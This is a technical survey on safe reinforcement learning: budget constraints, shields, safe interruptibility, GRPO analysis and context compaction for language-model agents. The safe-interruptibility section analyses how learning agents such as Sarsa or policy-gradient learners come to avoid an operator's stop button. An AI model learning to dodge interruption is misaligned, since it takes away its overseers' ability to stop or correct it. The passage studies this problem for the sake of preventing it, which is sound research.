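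No fixed weights on the three places lead an agent to this policy. If place 0 has the highest weight, the agent spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the others. If place 1 or place 2 has the highest weight, the agent stays there forever. If all the weights are equal, every policy is optimal, so maximising the weighted reward doesn't favour this policy over any other.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the weights to the state and let them change. The weight for a place rises while the agent is behind on its requirement there and falls while it is ahead, so it records the shortfall. They assume that some policy exceeds every requirement, that rewards are bounded, and that the average reward in each period is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. Under these assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and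 its average reward is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the weight updates.

The agent must keep updating the weights forever, because the policy it follows at any moment may be to stay in one place. The theorem also allows the agent to neglect a place for a million steps, as long as the agent eventually makes up for this.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give a guarantee for a finite number of steps. Their added variable z is the running total of constraint violations, less any surplus. They change the reward for each step to

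r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where Φ is 0 for negative z and rises for positive z, at first quadratically and then in a straight line. This is a potential-based bonus, except that the potential is deliberately not 0 at the end, so the total over T steps is the original reward minus a penalty for the final violation.

With high probability, both the regret and the total violation after T steps are at most of order √T, whereas earlier efficient algorithms for this setting had bounds of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants, which include a factor of S²A for S states and A actions. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can always travel between all the states that matter in the long run, and that some stationary policy is optimal. The algorithm also needs to know the reward and constraint functions, how much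 slack the constraint allows, and how much the starting state matters under the best policy.

In the paper's test of 32,000 steps, z could take up to about 23 million values. This number affects the running time but not the regret bound, because the agent already knows how z changes. It only has to learn p(s′ | s, a), and it can pool data from all values of z to do so.

The update rule for a history is also known, but in a general environment the agent can't combine its experience across histories in the same way. A budget is easy to add because the original state is already enough to predict everything except whether the agent has kept to the safety constraint.

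### Rules about the order of events

Suppose the courier must have its brakes checked between any two shortcuts. A variable with three values is enough to enforce this: "checked", "not checked since the last shortcut" and "rule broken". This variable is a finite automaton, like a reward machine. Adding it to the original state gives a product MDP, where breaking the rule means entering a bad state. The courier's budget is also an automaton, with the values 3, 2, 1, 0 and "overspent".

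*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such products for safety formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences. Any violation of a safety formula shows up after finitely many steps, and each formula has a finite automaton that recognises violations. "Never take two shortcuts without a check" is a safety formula, but "Eventually return to the depot" isn't, because no finite record proves that the robot will never return.

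### Shields and the risk on paths not taken

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would be unsafe. When no risk is acceptable, there is a shield that makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can do both in general if the permitted probability of harm is strictly between 0 and 1.

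In their example, the environment moves the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm, and the permitted probability of harm is 1/2. An agent that chooses harm on only one side stays within the limit, but one that would choose it on both sides is certain to cause harm. If the agent has gone left and proposes the harmful action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done on the right. The complete history doesn't contain this information, just as a lender's history doesn't contain what it would have done with a different applicant.

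Shields that check each state separately can fail badly. In one test by Heck and colleagues, such a shield had a limit of 1% but blocked nothing, and the agent had a 48% probability of reaching a bad state. A shield that used the history kept that probability to 1% and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices. In a corridor with a limit of 10%, a history-based shield allowed 20% of choices, while a similar shield without memory allowed 2%.

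*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a safety level to the state, the probability of harm still permitted. With each action, the agent commits in advance to a level for every possible next state. The average of these levels can't exceed the current level, and no state's level can be below the lowest probability of harm achievable from that state. In the left-right example, the agent could assign a level of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and then choose harm only on the left.

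This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns shields whose only inputs are the history and the proposed choice. The declared levels also give the shield information about what the agent may do on the other path. The 2025 method guarantees safety during and after training, but it requires knowing all the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

The 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaces these known probabilities with ranges estimated from samples, and the shield uses the worst probabilities within those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the permitted risk. The experiments used an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The 5% chance that the ranges are wrong is in addition to the permitted risk. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes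 so wide that no shield could stay within the permitted risk. Shields that used single estimates instead of ranges often exceeded it when samples were scarce.

The theorem about performance is much weaker than the one about safety. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some policy exceeds the required probability of safety by 0.05. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the learned and true transition probabilities. Even if all other errors are zero, the bound on the lost return is 18 for η = 0.01, 8.1 for η = 0.001 and 1.8 for η = 0.0001. The return can't exceed 10, so the first bound is trivial. In the experiments, however, as the number of samples grew, rewards came close to those of a shield that knew the true probabilities.

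Other recent shields make different assumptions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a known, finite set of states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also uses a learned estimate of risk, but for whole sequences of actions.

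*RECREG* (2026) relies on a backup policy that is safe enough from every starting state. If the risks permitted at each step add up to at most ε, the total probability of breaking the rule is also at most ε. In a run that never ends, the permitted risk per step must therefore shrink towards 0. For ε = 0.1, one could allow a risk of 0.05 at the first step and halve it at each later step, which leaves about 0.0001 for the tenth.

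### What the guarantees don't cover

All these theorems concern the costs and states in the model. Suppose one shortcut in ten really uses two units of the courier robot's budget, but the sensor always records one. If the robot takes three shortcuts, its recorded use stays within the budget every time, as the theorem guarantees, but its real use exceeds the budget in 27% of runs.

A shield may also group situations that differ in risk. Suppose the chance of an accident on the railway line is 1% in dry weather and 9% in wet weather, and both are equally common. A shield that ignores the weather might use the average, 5%, and allow one crossing under a limit of 5%. If urgent parcels arrive mostly when it rains, a robot that saves its crossing for them faces a risk close to 9%. The shield could cover both cases by using a range from 1% to 9%, but it would have to forbid the crossing.

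Writing the constraint as a list of forbidden histories avoids grouping them. Such a list can express any rule whose violation shows up in a finite record, including rules that no finite automaton can track. But it is hard to learn which histories are dangerous. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the courier's 80 situations would require 3.2 million samples, and its histories would require 28 billion. With twenty deliveries, the situations would require 6.4 million samples and the histories about 3 × 10¹⁶.

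In a single unbroken run, each history provides at most one sample. If the action taken after that history caused no harm, the standard 95% interval used in the 2026 paper still allows a probability of harm of up to 0.975. A shield that uses this upper limit would have to treat almost every action as dangerous. Checking a safety rule therefore requires assuming that some histories are alike.

### Safe interruptibility

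A person with a stop button does by hand what a shield does automatically, but the agent may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if no more will come.

One of their examples has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an operator may force the agent to take b and earn nothing. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 2 and always taking b in the first state is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, taking a is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account will stay in the first state.

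Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid the operator, because its update uses the largest Q-value in the next state, so the forced action doesn't lower the value of going there. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does learn to avoid the operator, because its update uses the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is forced. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

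For Q-learning, the gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's own policy provably goes to 0, with both values measured from the situations the interrupted agent reaches. This is a form of asymptotic optimality, so it ignores damage already done. The proof assumes a finite MDP in which every state can be reached from every other, along with the usual conditions on rewards and step sizes. The agent must also explore less and less, yet still try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions.

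Interruptions that always succeed could prevent this exploration, so the stop button has to fail sometimes. Under one permitted schedule, it works with probability 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button fails 7% of the time after a million steps, and it takes about 3 × 10⁴³ steps to become 99% reliable. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration.

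Another schedule sets the probability that the button works to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state. With c = 1, the button is 99% reliable after 10,000 visits. If the states are histories in an unbroken run, n is always 1, so the reliability stays at 1 − c, and with c = 1 the button never works. The theorem doesn't apply in this case, because no history-action pair can recur.

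Orseau and Armstrong prove a separate result for environments that may depend on the whole history. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and computable and the agent has a list of all such environments. The agent follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a while. They show that the agent's average gap from the optimal value goes to 0 even though people keep interrupting it.

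Here, eliminating wrong models replaces repeated visits. If a wrong model keeps leading to worse decisions, some sequence of actions will expose it, and in a deterministic environment one contradiction rules it out forever. The agent will eventually carry out such a sequence by chance without interruption, but this may take a very long time. If there are two actions, exposing the model takes ten particular actions in a row, and the operator tries to interrupt at every step, random exploration would need on the order of 10⁴⁶ steps. The agent is also uncomputable, so the result shows only that safe interruptibility is possible in principle for such environments.

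Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Ordinary policy gradient methods learn from the actual return, which includes whatever happens after an interruption, so they can learn to avoid the operator for the same reason Sarsa can.

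## Language models trained with the whole text as the state

Developers of language models routinely take the whole history as the state. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. After a first stage of training on existing text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the usual formulation. For a prompt x and tokens y₁, y₂, …,

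sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), aₜ = yₜ, sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ).

The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The reward is usually 0 until the response ends, and it is usually not discounted.

When the state is the whole text, the result is a history MDP in which the environment adds no observation and no reward before the end, so the next history is h′ = h a. The transitions are deterministic and known, and the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token continuations.

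If a program checks the response only when it is complete, the task resembles the lock with the blank screen. But many texts may be correct, and a model that has learned from existing text doesn't choose tokens at random. If the model can use tools or talk to a customer, as in the dispute about the sales chatbot, text it didn't write enters the history. The process is still a history MDP, but its transitions are no longer deterministic.

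### From GRPO to filtered fine-tuning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the training method that the company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the response gets the same advantage.

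In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) identify two structural assumptions behind this kind of training: the state is just the sequence of past actions, and the final reward is split evenly over the tokens. They argue that these assumptions turn the task into a contextual bandit, a problem with a single choice per prompt, where the choice is the entire response.

They then simplify GRPO's objective step by step. Let ρᵢₜ be the probability of token t of response i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The objective averages ρᵢₜAᵢ over the tokens, with two safeguards. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρᵢₜ far from 1, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty, which others had found to have little effect, and assume that the ratios stay within the range where clipping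 does nothing. Since the advantage is the same for all tokens in a response, it can move outside the inner sum:

J = E[(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ],

where |oᵢ| is the length of response i. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive advantage, and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage. The gradient therefore raises the log-probabilities of the tokens in correct responses and lowers those of the tokens in incorrect ones. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, sorted by the checker, with the sign reversed for the failures.

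GRPO reduces to a weight for each response. According to *SPPO* (2026), if a share p of responses is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for each correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each incorrect one. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the group has no effect.

Samineni and colleagues tested fine-tuning with equal weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

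| Model and task | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct responses | Fine-tuning on correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |

They call GRPO's performance comparable to that of fine-tuning on both kinds of response. This is fair for GSM8K, including with the larger Qwen3-8B (92.1 and 91.5), but on Countdown the 1.5B model did 5.5 points better with GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved no Countdown problems before or after training with any of the methods. Like an agent that has never opened the lock, a model that never finds a correct response has nothing to learn from.

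"Fine-tuning" here means a procedure that keeps drawing new responses from the current model. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested a simpler version that samples responses once from the starting model and trains on the correct ones. The task was to apply a series of filters and operations to a range of integers. With the same 73 training prompts, GRPO scored 77.8% on 300 test problems, while the simpler version scored 66.9%, slightly below the starting model's 67.3%. Sampling in three rounds, each time from the latest model, raised the simpler version's score to 70.1%, closing about 30% of its gap with GRPO. Chaudhry doesn't take this to contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose version resamples at every iteration and also trains on incorrect responses.

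### Which assumption does what

The problem is a contextual bandit because the environment adds nothing new while the model is writing, so choosing tokens one at a time allows the same behaviour as choosing a complete response at the start. The same would be true if the state were a short summary with deterministic transitions. If a search tool returned results halfway through, the state would still be the whole text, but the model could no longer choose the rest of its response in advance.

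The definition of the state also doesn't require the reward to be split evenly. Each unfinished text has its own value, which is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Suppose this chance is 50% at the start, 80% after a good first step and 0% after an arithmetic slip. The good step has an advantage of 0.3 and the slip has an advantage of −0.8, but GRPO gives both the same negative weight because the answer is wrong. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, uses the same states but trains a critic to estimate their values. *SPPO* notes that GRPO doesn't redefine the environment and treats the response as a single unit only when computing the advantage.

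The even split is also consistent with the policy gradient formula of Kar and colleagues, which weights each action by the total reward from that step on. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, that total is the same for every token. Good steps occur more often in correct responses and mistakes in incorrect ones, so averaging over many responses still separates them. The resulting estimates are noisier, but this seems to have mattered little in some tests. On GSM8K, Samineni and colleagues found that PPO scored 81.9 and GRPO 82.4 with one model, and 91.8 and 92.1 with another. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares GRPO that uses only the final outcome with a version that adds a critic-based filter. Retuning the learning rate brought the outcome-only version within half a point of the filtered one in mean accuracy.

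Dividing by the length of the response does introduce a bias. An advantage of −1 penalizes each token by 0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens, so training favors longer wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues attribute to this bias the growing length of responses during training, which DeepSeek had presented as a sign of better reasoning. In their Countdown test, incorrect responses became much longer under GRPO and under fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses, but not under fine-tuning on correct responses alone. The division can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chaudhry also saw longer responses with a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally.

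No step in the reduction from GRPO to fine-tuning depends on the state being the whole text. The same algebra would hold if the model were given a compact state instead, so we can't use the reduction to determine whether a compact state would help.

### The same lock and three puzzles

Yuan and Xie (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*. They first trained two small neural networks with deep Q-learning on a ten-step version of the lock. The network that saw the current level learned the code within 30,000 steps, while the one that saw all the earlier presses still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

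The number of histories alone doesn't explain this failure. If an episode lasts ten presses, 800,000 steps make 80,000 episodes, and an agent pressing at random would open the lock in about 78 of them. An agent that tried all 1,024 codes in turn would need at most 10,240 presses, fewer than the successful network took. The experiment shows that one kind of network and training method did badly with histories on a problem small enough to solve with a table.

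Yuan and Xie then trained language models on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to target squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid subject to inequalities). Each action was a complete move rather than a token. One version of each model received the first board and the list of moves, a second received only the current board, and a third received every board and every move. All versions had a short supervised warm-up, followed by GRPO with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. The environment supplied the current board during training, but a separate trained model predicted it in the tests. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts out of 128 per puzzle.

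| Model and what it saw | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, first board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |

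The paper's shorter summary of the results gives slightly different numbers for the first row (92.3, 2.5 and 0.2), but the differences are too small to matter. After the warm-up, Qwen3-4B solved Sokoban and Futoshiki in fewer than 1% of attempts whether it saw the list of moves or the current board, so the large differences arose during reinforcement learning. On puzzles harder than those in training, Qwen3-4B solved 31.6% of Sokoban and 42.6% of Futoshiki when it saw the current board, and none of either when it saw the list of moves.

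All versions used GRPO with a single final reward, so the argument of Samineni and colleagues applies equally to all of them. If GRPO is a kind of fine-tuning, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score on Futoshiki from almost zero to 75% when the model's input included the board.

The third and sixth rows matter most for whether the whole history can serve as the state. On Sokoban, a model that sees all the boards and moves solved 57.4% of puzzles, compared with 2.3% for one that sees only the first board and the moves. Both have the whole history as their state, because the first board and the moves determine every later board. Writing the boards out adds no information, but it saves the model from having to work them out. Removing the old boards and moves helped further, except for Qwen2.5-3B on the harder Sudoku puzzles, where the results were about equal.

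Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary training. First, the puzzles have a known compact state. Yuan and Xie suggest counterparts elsewhere, such as the current code in debugging or the lemmas established so far in a proof, but they didn't test these. Second, they let the models output only the next move, with no reasoning in text, because a model that may reason tends to write out future boards and solve the whole puzzle at once. A reasoning model can therefore put a compact state into its own history. The experiment compares boards with bare lists of moves, but the histories of most reasoning models contain much more than moves.

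### Two bounds

Yuan and Xie also prove two bounds for deterministic environments. If the state is the action history, the best policy found during training falls short of the optimal one by at most

H ε_opt + H C_hist ε_stat.

H is the number of steps, ε_opt is the optimisation error and ε_stat is the error in the estimated advantages. C_hist measures how rarely the current policy produces the optimal policy's histories. It is calculated from the ratio of each history's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the current policy. C_hist is the root mean square of this ratio over the histories the current policy produces, taken at the step and stage of training where it is largest.

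If the agent uses a learned model to track a compact state, the bound is

H ε_opt + H C_state ε_stat + 2H³ ε_P,

where C_state does the same for pairs of a state and an action, and ε_P is the largest probability that the model predicts the wrong next state. The last term can be substantial. With ten steps and ε_P = 0.001, it is 2, when the total reward can't exceed 10.

C_state is smaller than C_hist when different histories lead to the same state at the same step. For example, suppose a Sudoku has six blanks, the optimal policy fills them in a fixed order, and the current policy fills them correctly in random order. There are 720 possible orders, so C_hist is √720, or about 27. The board doesn't show the order in which the cells were filled, so C_state is only about 7.7. With 20 blanks, C_hist is about 1.6 billion and C_state is about 1,400.

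Yuan and Xie use the lock to illustrate the difference between C_hist and C_state, but the two can be equal there. An agent that presses at random makes the tenth correct press, at level 9, on its tenth step with probability 1/1,024, and only one history leads there. C_hist and C_state are therefore both 32 for this agent on the ten-step lock, and both double with every two further steps. The bounds depend on how often the agent reaches the levels, not on how few levels the lock has. Both are upper bounds, so a larger bound for histories doesn't prove that an agent using histories must do worse.

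### Whether networks generalise across histories

Earlier sections counted histories because a table needs a separate entry for each one. A neural network has no such entries, and training it on one text changes its predictions for others, so the number of possible texts need not limit it.

After training with Chaudhry's best version of GRPO, the model solved 78.8% of 300 unseen problems, up from 67.3%. A control that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 63.7%, so the model hadn't merely learned to present its answers better. A table with a separate entry for each text could have learned nothing about these unseen problems. The exponential lower bounds for learning from histories don't contradict the model's improvement, because they concern environments where observations give no help before the end and the learner has no prior knowledge of the answer.

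However, how well a network generalises depends on the network and the text. In the puzzle experiments, Qwen2.5-3B succeeded in 61.3% of Futoshiki attempts when given a list of moves, while Qwen3-4B succeeded in 0.1% with the same kind of list, although the number of histories was the same for both.

To isolate generalisation, Yuan and Xie repeated the training but replaced GRPO's estimate of each move's advantage with the correct value, computed by a program. They also left out the warm-up and used easier Sokoban puzzles. For comparison, they trained models on larger sets of worked solutions without reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for models given the list of moves, then for models given the current board.

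| Model and training | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correct advantages | 90.8 / 97.8 | 18.2 / 33.0 | 54.8 / 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct advantages | 28.9 / 83.4 | 0.2 / 94.2 | 44.1 / 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, worked solutions | 76.0 / 82.4 | 2.2 / 56.2 | 57.9 / 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, worked solutions | 48.0 / 51.3 | 5.3 / 52.5 | 12.4 / 36.6 |

Yuan and Xie read the first two rows as evidence that compact states improve generalisation, since models did better with the current board than with the list of moves in every case. But the gap varies widely. For Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, it shrinks from 75 points under GRPO to 10 with correct advantages and 5 with worked solutions. The model could learn to use the list of moves in that game, and most of its trouble under GRPO came from having to learn from a rare final reward. On Sokoban, the gap remains large even with worked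 solutions, probably because the model has to simulate all the earlier pushes to know where the boxes are, whereas a move in Sudoku or Futoshiki just fills one cell.

Yuan and Xie also tested which parts of its input a model uses after training on all boards and moves. Without the current board, Qwen3-4B solved almost nothing. With only the current board, its score fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. They conclude that such models rely mainly on the current board, but the Sokoban result fits that conclusion poorly. Either the model had come to depend on the earlier boards, although they add nothing to the current one, or it did worse because it wasn't trained on such short inputs.

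For language models, how often the starting model already succeeds is more relevant than the number of possible histories. Yuan and Xie cite a lower bound by Foster and colleagues for training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the worst case, the number of responses needed grows with the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response. If the starting model is right once in 1,000 attempts and the penalty is weak, this factor is about 1,000, however many texts are possible. In Chaudhry's test, the starting model solved 98 of 100 sampled problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO made its successes more reliable but didn't raise this number.

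### Agents that compress their own history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The history of an agent that works for hours no longer fits in that window, so the agent has to shorten it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a summary replaces the agent's internal state and the agent then acts on the summary instead of the full history.

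Discarding old text can do harm even when the task itself has a compact state. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model its own earlier attempts at a problem, each with its reward, and asked it to try again. Its answers improved as the record grew, without any change to the model's parameters, and got worse when the record was short or the rewards were missing. One task was to make 24 from four numbers. The numbers fully describe the problem, but an agent that keeps only those has no record of what it has already tried.

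*FOCUS* (2026) states that, ideally, future behaviour would have approximately the same probabilities given the summary and the goal as given the full history, which is similar to the definition of an information state. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) instructs the model that its summary "must contain everything needed to continue the task", but the instruction doesn't ensure that it will. Yuan and Xie object more generally that existing summarisation methods don't enforce the Markov property, so compression alone doesn't produce a Markov state.

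*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* replaces this standard with one that experimenters can check, counting a summary as sufficient if the agent's success rate falls by no more than a tenth. The paper proves that the success rate falls by at most the difference between the agent's action probabilities with and without the full history, summed over all steps. An agent that matches the original agent's behaviour would therefore succeed as often, but an agent can also succeed by acting differently.

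In this work, short programs produce the summaries by updating a record after every step, for example of where the agent is and which cupboards it has searched. On three of six kinds of household task, they cut the text the model reads per step by 69% to 71%. The success rates were 96%, 85% and 74%, compared with 100%, 74% and 76% for the full history. *ACON* (2025) instead has a language model write the summaries and uses feedback to refine the model's instructions. Its success rates on the same three kinds of task were 100%, 25% and 83%. When the agent had to place two objects, the programs cut the text by only 7%, and on a science task about forces their record was slightly longer than the full history. Over all the tasks and three runs, the programs' success rate was 1.7 points higher than that of the full history, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 5.3.

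These results show that the agent can do without most of its history on many tasks, but they don't show that the summary is an information state. An information state must allow predictions as good as those from the full history, whatever that history is, and the tests only measure average success on a sample. The largest household category had 47 test tasks. If a summary dropped a fact needed in one task out of 100, there would be a 62% chance that none of the 47 needed it. A shorter text can also help a model by removing distractions, which could offset the harm from a lost fact in the average.

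Other recent methods have the same limitation. *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to decide when the agent can replace an earlier step with a summary. On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, this cut tokens by 52%, while the average reward went from 0.699 to 0.703. The training labels come from judging whether recorded runs still needed the original step, and Wang and colleagues state that a label is not guaranteed to hold for every possible continuation.

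Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, come closest to the theory of belief states. They assume that a summary induces a belief about the hidden state of the task, and they want that belief to be as certain as possible. Since nobody can observe the hidden state, they ask the model what progress it has made and what information it still needs, and measure how uncertain it is about each token of its answer. Training the model to keep this uncertainty low improved its accuracy on questions about very long texts. At 3.5 million tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.5, compared with 71.1 for the same kind of agent without this training signal. Lower uncertainty was also associated with higher accuracy before any such training. But a summary that states a wrong fact with certainty would also score well on this measure.
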